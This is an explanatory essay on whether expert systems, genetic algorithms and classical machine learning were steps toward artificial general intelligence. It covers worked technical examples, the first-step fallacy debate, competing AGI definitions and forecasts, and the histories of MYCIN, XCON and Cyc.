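# Are Expert Systems, Genetic Algorithms and Classical Machine Learning Steps Toward Artificial General Intelligence?

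## What expert systems, genetic algorithms and machine learning are

Expert systems, genetic algorithms and machine learning are three ways of making computers solve problems that seem to call for intelligence. For decades researchers mostly applied them to one narrow job at a time. People still disagree about whether that work was an early step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person, or produced useful programs without bringing AGI closer.

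### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts, and an inference engine, which works out what follows from them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an insiders' account of a 1970s medical expert system, adds that people should be able to understand such a program and easily add new knowledge to it.

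Here is a knowledge base of three rules. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022), a short history of AI, gives the rule about white blood cells as an example. The other two are invented.

- If the patient's white blood cell count is below 2,500, then the patient has a low white cell count.
- If the patient has a low white cell count and a fever, then the patient may have a serious infection.
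- If the patient may have a serious infection, then order a blood culture.

A nurse types in a white cell count of 1,900 and a fever. The engine compares these facts with the "if" half of every rule. Only the blood-count rule matches, so the engine adds "low white cell count" to its list of facts. That fact and the fever together satisfy the infection rule, whose conclusion then satisfies the rule about the blood culture. Engineers call this forward chaining. Backward chaining uses the same rules but starts with the question of whether to order a blood culture. It finds the rule that would answer the question, then looks for rules that would establish that rule's conditions, and continues until it reaches facts it can only get by asking the nurse. MYCIN mostly worked backward, which suits a program that has to gather its evidence by asking questions.

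The same engine can give tax advice if its medical rules are replaced with rules about tax, because the engine itself contains no medical knowledge. All the expertise therefore has to come from people, usually through long interviews in which a "knowledge engineer" turns what a specialist does into rules. If no rule covers a patient's illness, the system gives no diagnosis. In return, people can read the system's chain of reasoning and dispute it line by line.

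### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds new ones from the best by recombination and random change. The score is the fitness function. A standard teaching problem, which Modeling Commons' *Simple Genetic Algorithm* uses, is to find a string of bits that are all ones. The fitness of a string is then the number of ones in it. Suppose the strings have six bits and the computer starts with four random ones:

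| String | Fitness | Chance in each draw for a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 011011 | 4 | 40% |
| 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| 001010 | 2 | 20% |
| 000100 | 1 | 10% |

Selection here is random, but fitter strings are more likely to be chosen. Suppose it picks 110100 and 011011 as parents. Crossover cuts both after the third bit and swaps the tails, which gives the children 110011 and 011100. Mutation then flips an occasional bit at random. Here it turns 110011 into 111011, raising its score from 4 to 5, and 011100 into 011000, lowering its score from 3 to 2. If the children replace the two weakest strings, the average fitness of the population rises from 2.5 to 3.5 in one round, and the best string is one bit away from the answer. The harmful mutation will probably disappear within a few rounds, since a string with a low score is seldom chosen as a parent.

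Genetic algorithms are of interest when people can score a solution but cannot write one, unlike in this problem, where anyone can write down six ones. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, works through the example of finding good strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each string encodes a strategy, and its fitness is how well the strategy does in play. For John Holland, who developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, the attraction was that evolved programs can solve problems their own creators do not fully understand, as he wrote for general readers in *Genetic Algorithms*. People still have to supply the fitness function and choose how a string represents a solution. The computer does the rest, though it may need a great many rounds when the strings are long. Six bits allow only 64 strings, but a hundred bits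 allow about 10<sup>30</sup>.

### Machine learning and gradient descent

Machine learning fits a program to data or experience. "Classical" machine learning here means the methods that came before today's large general models and that people trained for one task at a time. The smallest learner has one adjustable number. Suppose a courier charges £3 for a 1 kg parcel and £6 for a 2 kg parcel, and the program has to learn the price per kilogram, *w*, from these two examples. If it first guesses *w* = 1, it predicts £1 and £2, which are too low by £2 and £4. The total error, found by adding the squares of these errors, is 4 + 16 = 20.

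The learner now needs to know which way to move *w*, and it can calculate this. The total error is (*w* − 3)² + (2*w* − 6)², and at *w* = 1 the slope of that curve is −20, which means that the error falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent is the rule of taking a step downhill in proportion to the slope:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 2 and the error drops from 20 to 5. The next steps take *w* to 2.5 and then 2.75, each halving the remaining distance to 3. With a step size of 0.2, *w* would jump from 1 to 5 and back again, never reaching 3. With more adjustable numbers, the program follows the same procedure, calculating a slope for each number and changing them all at once.

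The examples in this case are labelled data, or inputs paired with the right answers, and people usually have to provide the labels. Other learners get a reward instead. They try actions, receive a score, and shift toward whatever scored well. The AI company DeepMind trained programs this way to play arcade games. A reward serves much the same purpose as a fitness function, but gradient descent uses the score to calculate a direction of improvement, while a genetic algorithm makes random changes and keeps those that score well.

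### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and sends a signal that depends on the total. In the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s, a unit fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A single layer of such units cannot compute some simple functions. For example, no single unit can fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, but their sum could not. The threshold also could not be negative, because the unit must not fire when both inputs are off. No numbers meet all these conditions. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a general analysis of such limits in 1969. Adding a layer of "hidden" units between input and output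 solves the problem. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first.

Extra layers make it difficult to tell what a weight deep inside the network contributed to an error at the output. The usual solution is backpropagation. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the computer starts at the output and works backward, calculating how a change in each connection would affect the gap between the actual and desired output. These calculations give the slopes that gradient descent needs.

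A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The first stage needs hardly any labelling by hand, since the next word of any existing sentence is already the right answer. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, while the courier example had one. Shadbolt puts GPT-3's training data at 45 terabytes. People could adapt that one model to a wide range of tasks, which is the main practical difference from classical machine learning.

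An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, and the model outputs an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. One way to measure agents is by the length of the tasks they can complete. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks of nearly five hours (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

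### Narrow AI and AGI

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate at least a hundred million positions a second but had no use outside chess. AGI here means a system that can learn and do about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Breadth is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

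Other people define AGI differently, and the definition can change the answer for the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the term as contested rather than merely immature. It notes that when researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

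OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological definition, under which an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests, covering ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weighting is debatable, since a system could lose the ten points for memory storage and still do a great deal of paid work.

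Four academics at the University of California San Diego reached a much more generous verdict in a comment for *Nature*. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they hold that current language models already show general intelligence, citing evidence that ranges from ordinary conversation to gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problems in several fields. They argue that a fair test cannot require a machine to know and do everything, since no person can.

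Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who review the survey, find that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement over dates, but that much of it remains when forecasters use the same definition.

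By autumn 2026, people were debating whether AGI had already arrived. In 2022, Shadbolt had thought it unlikely to arrive any time soon. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a system must work out without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the doubters Musser interviewed, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

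Whether today's language models are already AGI affects how we judge the older techniques. If they are, we can examine how they work to see what expert systems, genetic algorithms and classical machine learning contributed. If they are not, AGI requires something still missing, and a technique that contributed nothing to language models might yet supply it.

### A short timeline

The three techniques were contemporaries and, to some extent, rivals. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two camps in the 1950s, one that treated the computer as a machine for manipulating symbols and one that treated it as a medium for modelling the brain. By 1970 the symbolic camp, which produced expert systems, had nearly all the money and students. Neural networks revived in the mid-1980s and became dominant in the 2010s, helped by data from the Web and much faster hardware. According to Shadbolt's figures, the processors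 used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 were about a million times as powerful as Deep Blue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing proposes the imitation game, now known as the Turing test |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop gives artificial intelligence its name |
| Late 1950s | Rosenblatt develops the perceptron |
| Mid-1960s | Work begins at Stanford on DENDRAL, a chemistry program built around specialist knowledge |
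| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish their analysis of single-layer perceptrons |
| 1975 | Holland publishes his book on genetic algorithms |
| 1980s | Companies sell expert systems widely; work starts on Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense; backpropagation revives neural networks |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo, a neural network combined with search, beats Lee Sedol |
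| 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 appears; a research team reports "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model |
| 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Huang and Brockman say that AGI has arrived |

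## What it means for one technology to be a step toward another

People who call a chess program a step toward AGI may mean that general systems contain it, that their designers learned from it, that its success shows AGI is near, or that engineers used it to build something better. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, so they need separate names and tests.

### Four meanings of "step"

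| Sense | Claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The technique is a working part of the later system | The later system does not contain it, or works just as well without it |
| Ancestor | The builders of the later system took ideas from the technique, even if they dropped the technique itself | The builders got those ideas elsewhere (a resemblance is not enough) |
| Indicator | Success with the technique is evidence of how near the later system is | The success was just as likely if the later system was far away |
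| Tool | People used the technique to build the later system without making it part of that system | The builders did not use it, or gained nothing from it |

The Wright brothers' work contains an example of each. They flew gliders from 1900 to 1902 and a powered aeroplane in December 1903. The aeroplane was in large part a bigger glider with an engine and propellers. The glider's control system, which balanced the craft by twisting the wings, was a component, because the aeroplane kept it. Otto Lilienthal's earlier German glider was an ancestor. The brothers learned from its curved wings but gave up his method of steering by swinging his body. The small wind tunnel they built in 1901 to compare model wings was a tool, because no part of it went into the aeroplane.

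The glides of 1902 were also good evidence that powered flight was near. Wilbur Wright had already divided the problem into wings, power and control. Once the gliders had good wings and a pilot could control them, they mainly lacked a light enough engine with efficient propellers, and petrol engines already existed. Without that division of the problem, a long glide would have been much weaker evidence, because gliding a long way downhill doesn't help anyone build an engine.

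Alchemy passes some of these tests and fails another. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) recalled that alchemists could distil mercury from what looked like dirt, and that this success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for centuries. The success was worthless as an indicator, because heating the ore releases mercury already in it and would have worked whether or not anyone could ever make gold. Dreyfus notes that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only by working on the atomic nucleus. Chemists kept using distillation, however, so it is both an ancestor of chemistry and a component of chemical practice today.

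Climbing a tree to reach the moon fails all four tests, even though it brings the climber closer. A 100-metre tree covers about one four-millionth of the distance. Progress can be measured on a single scale, in metres, and every branch adds to it. But this progress is no evidence that the climber will reach the moon, because trees stop growing and the climber has no way to continue from the top.

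Arithmetic makes the indicator test exact. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and then a program beats the world chess champion. If the win was equally likely whether AGI was near or far, the estimate should stay at 20%. If the win was three times as likely with AGI near, the odds move from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. People who disagree about whether a success is an indicator disagree about how much more likely it was with AGI near than with AGI far.

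### The optimistic argument

The case for treating narrow successes as progress toward AGI runs as follows:

1. Narrow systems already do part of what minds do.
2. Those parts lie on one scale with general intelligence.
3. So each success with a narrow system shortens the distance to general intelligence.

The conclusion that AGI will arrive also requires the premise that nothing further along the scale blocks the way. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman supplied it in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, which Dreyfus quotes. They put existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence" and wrote, "Is there any reason to suppose that we shall never get there? None whatever." Paul Armer, whose continuum they were using, more cautiously allowed that machines might have an upper limit, but he saw no evidence that existing machines were close to it.

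The second premise rested on a broader belief about intelligence. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a history saying that many of the first AI researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else. If they were right, a chess program would use some of the same principles as other intelligent behaviour, and improving it would teach researchers about intelligence in general.

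Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon drew this kind of inference in 1958. Based on their work on logic and chess, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would enable computers to prove an important theorem and compose serious music within ten years. Their chess program was still full of bugs. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Ray Kurzweil made a different prediction in 2005. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes him as saying that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them into larger designs. This is mostly a component claim, meaning that a general system will contain the narrow methods as parts. It could be true even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

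### The first-step fallacy

The best-known objection began with machine translation. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the subject, looked back at its first year of research. Researchers had quickly solved many problems and felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because they had solved the simplest problems and the "few" that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research by the mid-1960s without getting a system that worked well.

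Researchers tend to solve easy problems first, so a run of early successes is likely whether the remaining problems will take two years or sixty, and the ratio in the arithmetic above is close to one.

Dreyfus applied the point to AI as a whole. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces the name "first-step fallacy" to Bar-Hillel and quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon. Mitchell found that in later decades people described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps, or first steps, toward something much more general. In her view the obstacle each time was common sense, the everyday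 background knowledge that people use without noticing.

Dreyfus had a reason for expecting the early successes to stop. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

- simple association, such as looking up words one at a time in a mechanical dictionary
- everyday activity without fixed rules, such as understanding a sentence in context
- formal problems that a computer can work through completely, such as noughts and crosses
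- formal problems too large to work through completely, such as chess

Programs had done well at simple association and small formal problems. Dreyfus argued that people handle the other two areas differently, by sensing what matters in a situation before they analyse it. He concluded that a program's success at looking up words did not indicate that it would succeed at understanding them. If he was right, the second premise of the optimistic argument is false.

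Even if he was wrong about the four areas, a success doesn't show that the goal is close unless someone can say what remains to be done and why it is no harder than what came before. The Wrights could say that in 1902, but the translation researchers could not.

The objection does not affect the component and ancestor claims. A technique can be a useless guide to how near AGI is and still become part of the system that achieves it, as distillation passed from alchemy into chemistry. The objection also does not show that AGI is far away, since evidence that is equally likely whether AGI is near or far should not change an estimate. Dreyfus (1992) accepted this in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, where he declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but added that the failure did not make this sort of AI impossible.

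### Replies to the objection

Some researchers replied that particular systems were steps. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this case in April 2021 in the comments on Eevee🔹's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a forum post about Mitchell's paper. Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it misguided to deny that the system was a step toward general intelligence. A user could put a few examples of a new task into the prompt, and GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training.

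This answers the first-step objection better than another chess victory would. A chess program that gets better at chess shows no sign of being able to do anything else, whereas few-shot learning is itself a modest ability to take on new tasks, which is part of what "general" means. The ARC tests are meant to measure something similar. Ngo commented only briefly and did not estimate how far the ability would go. In hindsight, GPT-3 was at least an ancestor of today's general models, whose makers kept and extended its basic method of training a large network to predict text.

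Other critics of Dreyfus pointed out that claiming AI has hit a ceiling requires evidence too. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, granted that the problem of common sense was still unsolved, but wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". Researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s, and one of the main ideas for attacking it, a logic in which new facts can overturn old conclusions, dated only from the late 1970s. Seymour Papert had been much ruder in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

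Dreyfus replied by rewriting Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have put it, with the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence. No one had proved that the stone was impossible either, so the parody shows that the lack of an impossibility proof is not a reason for optimism. But the same passage could have been written about powered flight in 1890, so the parody doesn't show that AI resembles alchemy.

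Dreyfus also made predictions. In 1965 he wrote that machines were near their limit. He thought computers could make only limited progress in chess without human help, and that machines able to deal with everyday language "could not be digital computers". Deep Blue beat Kasparov 32 years later, largely by fast calculation, and today's language models run on digital computers. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the hand-written symbolic programs of the time. On that reading, Muehlhauser finds his criticism of 1960s AI largely correct and impressive in hindsight. The defence works better for language than for chess, because Deep Blue used search and a scoring system built largely by hand.

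Deep Blue was also evidence against the optimists' view. If chess had contained the core of human thought, a machine that beat the world champion should have been useful for other tasks too, but Deep Blue was useful only for chess.

A sceptic can avoid Dreyfus's mistake by attaching a date or a probability to the claimed ceiling. In the same forum discussion as Ngo, the commenter lukeprog complained that sceptics such as Mitchell seldom did this, and that it was impossible to tell whether they expected later dates than people who had published forecasts. Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell occasionally mentioned a century or more.

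### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the second premise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of these and no neutral way to weight them, so two reasonable people could combine the same test results into very different totals.

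Here is an invented example with just two abilities, each scored out of 100:

| | Chess | Conversation | Total, equal weights | Total, conversation counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 37 |
| System B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

System A is more intelligent under the first weighting and System B under the second. No fact about the two systems determines which weighting is right. Hendrycks and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they weighted the ten abilities in their AGI score equally.

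The criticism does not apply when one system is better than another at everything, because people can then agree that it is ahead without agreeing on a scale. In the example, a third system that scored 95 at chess and 60 at conversation would beat both of the others however the two skills were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A single number would also lose little information if machines that were good at one thing were usually good at the rest. People's scores on different mental tests do tend to rise together, but nobody could have guessed from Deep Blue's chess how well it would hold a conversation. The premise of one scale is therefore very weak for the older, single-purpose systems.

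AI is likely to have what they call "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman ability and errors that few people would make. It follows that a single spectacular success or ridiculous failure proves little about a system's general ability. Mitchell had drawn a stronger conclusion from failures. She cited image classifiers that misclassify pictures altered in ways no person would notice, and took such errors as a clear sign that the systems do not understand their data as people do.

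Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that the errors are unlike human ones but deny that they show a lack of intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair for a single odd mistake, but it would be less convincing if a system failed in most unfamiliar situations, since coping with those is a large part of being general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

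### What past forecasters predicted

Critics often say that after every early success, AI researchers announced that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that this was mainly true of the years from 1956 to about 1973.

Marvin Minsky came closest to making the optimistic argument set out above. In 1967 he listed programs that played games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language, called them "the beginnings", and predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good relied more on the idea of a single scale. In 1962 he reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for slightly more. He guessed that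 this would lead to an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the most famous predictions are less clear than they look. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains many other errors. Mitchell's list of overconfident forecasts includes Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work. That softens the prediction only slightly, because a comparative advantage means being *relatively* better at something, and people could have one even if machines were able to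 do every job.

Mitchell also quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Shannon was more cautious elsewhere in the early 1960s. He suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer that spread each function over many parts, and wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

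The field as a whole was divided. In a survey reported in the early 1970s, 27% of the computer scientists who responded expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The sample was 67 British and American researchers in or near the field, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the survey was done. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in AI expected success within a couple of decades.

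The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly commercial. Companies wanted expert systems to save money on particular jobs, and by 1988 the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars to billions. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but ended with a warning that named the first-step fallacy. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers discussed the danger of inflated expectations.

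Mitchell describes Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, both launched in the 1980s, as aiming at much broader abilities. But of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three from between 1971 and 1992 gave a date for human-level AI. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power, and none seems to have had much to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser's collection is small and probably biased, since about 70% of it comes from three groups of people, so other forecasts may be missing. On this evidence, though, expert systems mainly disappointed customers and investors who had expected more from programs for narrow jobs, and that disappointment is a poor example of a failed prediction of AGI.

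## Expert systems: is general intelligence mostly stored knowledge?

Most buyers of expert systems wanted a program for one job, but two of the technology's leading advocates, Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, had much broader aims. Feigenbaum had helped build DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, and Lenat had written programs that searched for new mathematical ideas. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains, and its method of reasoning matters much less. They called this the knowledge principle. If it holds for intelligence in general, people could build AGI by putting enough knowledge into a machine.

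### The argument from DENDRAL

Their clearest evidence came from DENDRAL, which worked out how the atoms in a molecule are joined. A chemist supplied the formula and some laboratory measurements. For the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, the number of structures left to consider fell as the program's builders gave it more chemistry:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
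| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The last set of rules removed more than a million candidates and left only one, so there was nothing left to search. The alternative to using chemical knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out, was a computer 43 million times as powerful. These figures show that knowledge can take the place of search. But because the comparison varies only the chemical knowledge, it doesn't show how much the reasoning method matters.

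Getting from chemistry to general intelligence took several more premises:

1. Expert systems do difficult work well with very simple reasoning methods, so their power comes from their rules.
2. They fail on unexpected problems because they lack the general knowledge that people fall back on, and the knowledge of other fields from which people draw analogies.
3. Intelligence requires no undiscovered method of reasoning. Strategies for thinking are themselves knowledge, and people can add them to the program.
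4. The knowledge that adults share comes to about a million concepts, few enough to enter by hand.
5. A program that has enough of this knowledge can learn the rest by reading, and can then make discoveries.

Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the knowledge principle "overwhelming" and the evidence for the second premise "strong", but claimed only a "moderate basis" for their plan to hand-code knowledge first and then have the system learn by reading and discovery.

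### What MYCIN's rules could do

MYCIN, the medical program, is a good test of the first premise. It advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections and had only a few hundred rules. In plain English, one of them runs:

- If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

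The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Specialists chose these numbers by judgement. Suppose a second rule, invented for this example, gives *Bacteroides* a factor of 0.5 because the infection began in the gut. Adding the two would give 1.1, which is more than certainty. MYCIN instead treated the first rule as leaving a doubt of 0.4, and let the second rule remove half of it:

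0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order of the rules doesn't change the total, and favourable evidence can never push it above 1. But the formula assumes that the two rules rest on separate evidence. If both depend on the same underlying fact, the program counts that fact twice, so the people who write the rules have to watch for this.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected a treatment for each from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing who or what had prescribed them. The judges rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical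 student scored 30%.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better. But with a few hundred rules and a simple chaining procedure, it matched specialists at choosing drugs for one disease, which strongly supports the first premise. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

XCON, first called R1, went into daily use at the computer maker DEC, where it worked out which parts a customer's order had to include and how they fitted together. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, a critical history of Lenat's work, puts the saving at $40 million a year. But XCON was hard to keep up to date. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Any change could interfere with rules that already worked. The savings were large enough to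 justify this effort for DEC, but a general system would need the same upkeep for every subject it covered.

### Brittleness

Expert systems tend to fail suddenly at the edge of what their rules cover, a weakness engineers call brittleness. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, someone asks a skin-disease program about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program might diagnose measles, because the age and the spots match its rules and no rule excludes cars. The specialists never imagined that anyone would ask about one. An engineer could add a check that the patient is alive, but that would still let through other cases the specialists hadn't considered, such as a potted plant.

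John McCarthy gave a more dangerous example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died of untreated diarrhoea. MYCIN had no representation of death or of how an illness progresses, so it could not detect the problem. McCarthy expected the doctor to notice, so MYCIN could help a doctor but not replace one.

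Combining many expert systems would not have solved this, because each used its own simplifications. A factory scheduling program might treat a milling machine as an object that is either free or busy. If someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, people can see that it will still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program can't work this out because it doesn't represent the base plate. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that expert systems could work together only if they shared a large store of common sense.

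### The plan for Cyc

Lenat had begun building that store in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His earlier program EURISKO had stopped producing new ideas, and he blamed its small stock of knowledge. In an interview for WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was hitting the same "brick wall", which he took to be the lack of common sense.

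The plan was for people to start by entering common knowledge into Cyc by hand. Once Cyc had enough, it would learn faster by reading than from people typing. When it had learned everything humanity knew, it would do its own research.

The crucial moment would come when Cyc gained knowledge faster by reading than from people typing it in. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected hand entry to continue at a fairly constant rate and learning to speed up as the learner knew more. If both assumptions are right, reading must eventually overtake typing. They guessed that Cyc would need 20% to 50% of common knowledge to be useful, and said the way to find out was to build it.

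Lenat and Feigenbaum based their total of a million concepts on several rough estimates. Marvin Minsky had suggested that a person forms four new long-term memories an hour, which makes 800,000 over some 200,000 hours of growing up. Another estimate was 30,000 encyclopedia articles times 30 concepts each, or 900,000. They expected the hand-coding to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

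Cyc's staff worked through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, mainly to record what the writers had left out. If an article mentioned that factories burn coke to turn ore into metal, the staff recorded that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. Lenat (1995) gives other examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

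Lenat knew he was gambling. *Doug Lenat*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", quotes his advice to take any 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works.

### Two early objections

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to engineering details without explaining what makes a database entry mean something. In his view, meaning depends partly on who is using a statement, where and for what. The sentence "the meeting starts in ten minutes", for instance, is no use to a system that cannot tell what time it is. Smith also thought that knowledge required taking part in the world, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought it enough to describe activities such as seeing and moving in sufficient detail for a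 program to understand people doing them.

Roger Schank, who had built programs that read news stories, came closer to agreeing with them. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) wrote that inference engines were "pretty simple pieces of software" and that any intelligence lay in how people had organised the knowledge. Companies advertised the engine as the clever part because their investors wanted a single product to sell many times. Schank also accepted that intelligence needs a huge amount of knowledge.

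But Schank denied that rules could capture expertise in complex fields. Experts remember particular cases, including exceptions and things that confused them, and each new case changes them a little. An interviewer who asks only for rules misses most of this. A system that keeps applying the same rules also never improves, and for Schank, intelligence meant improving over time.

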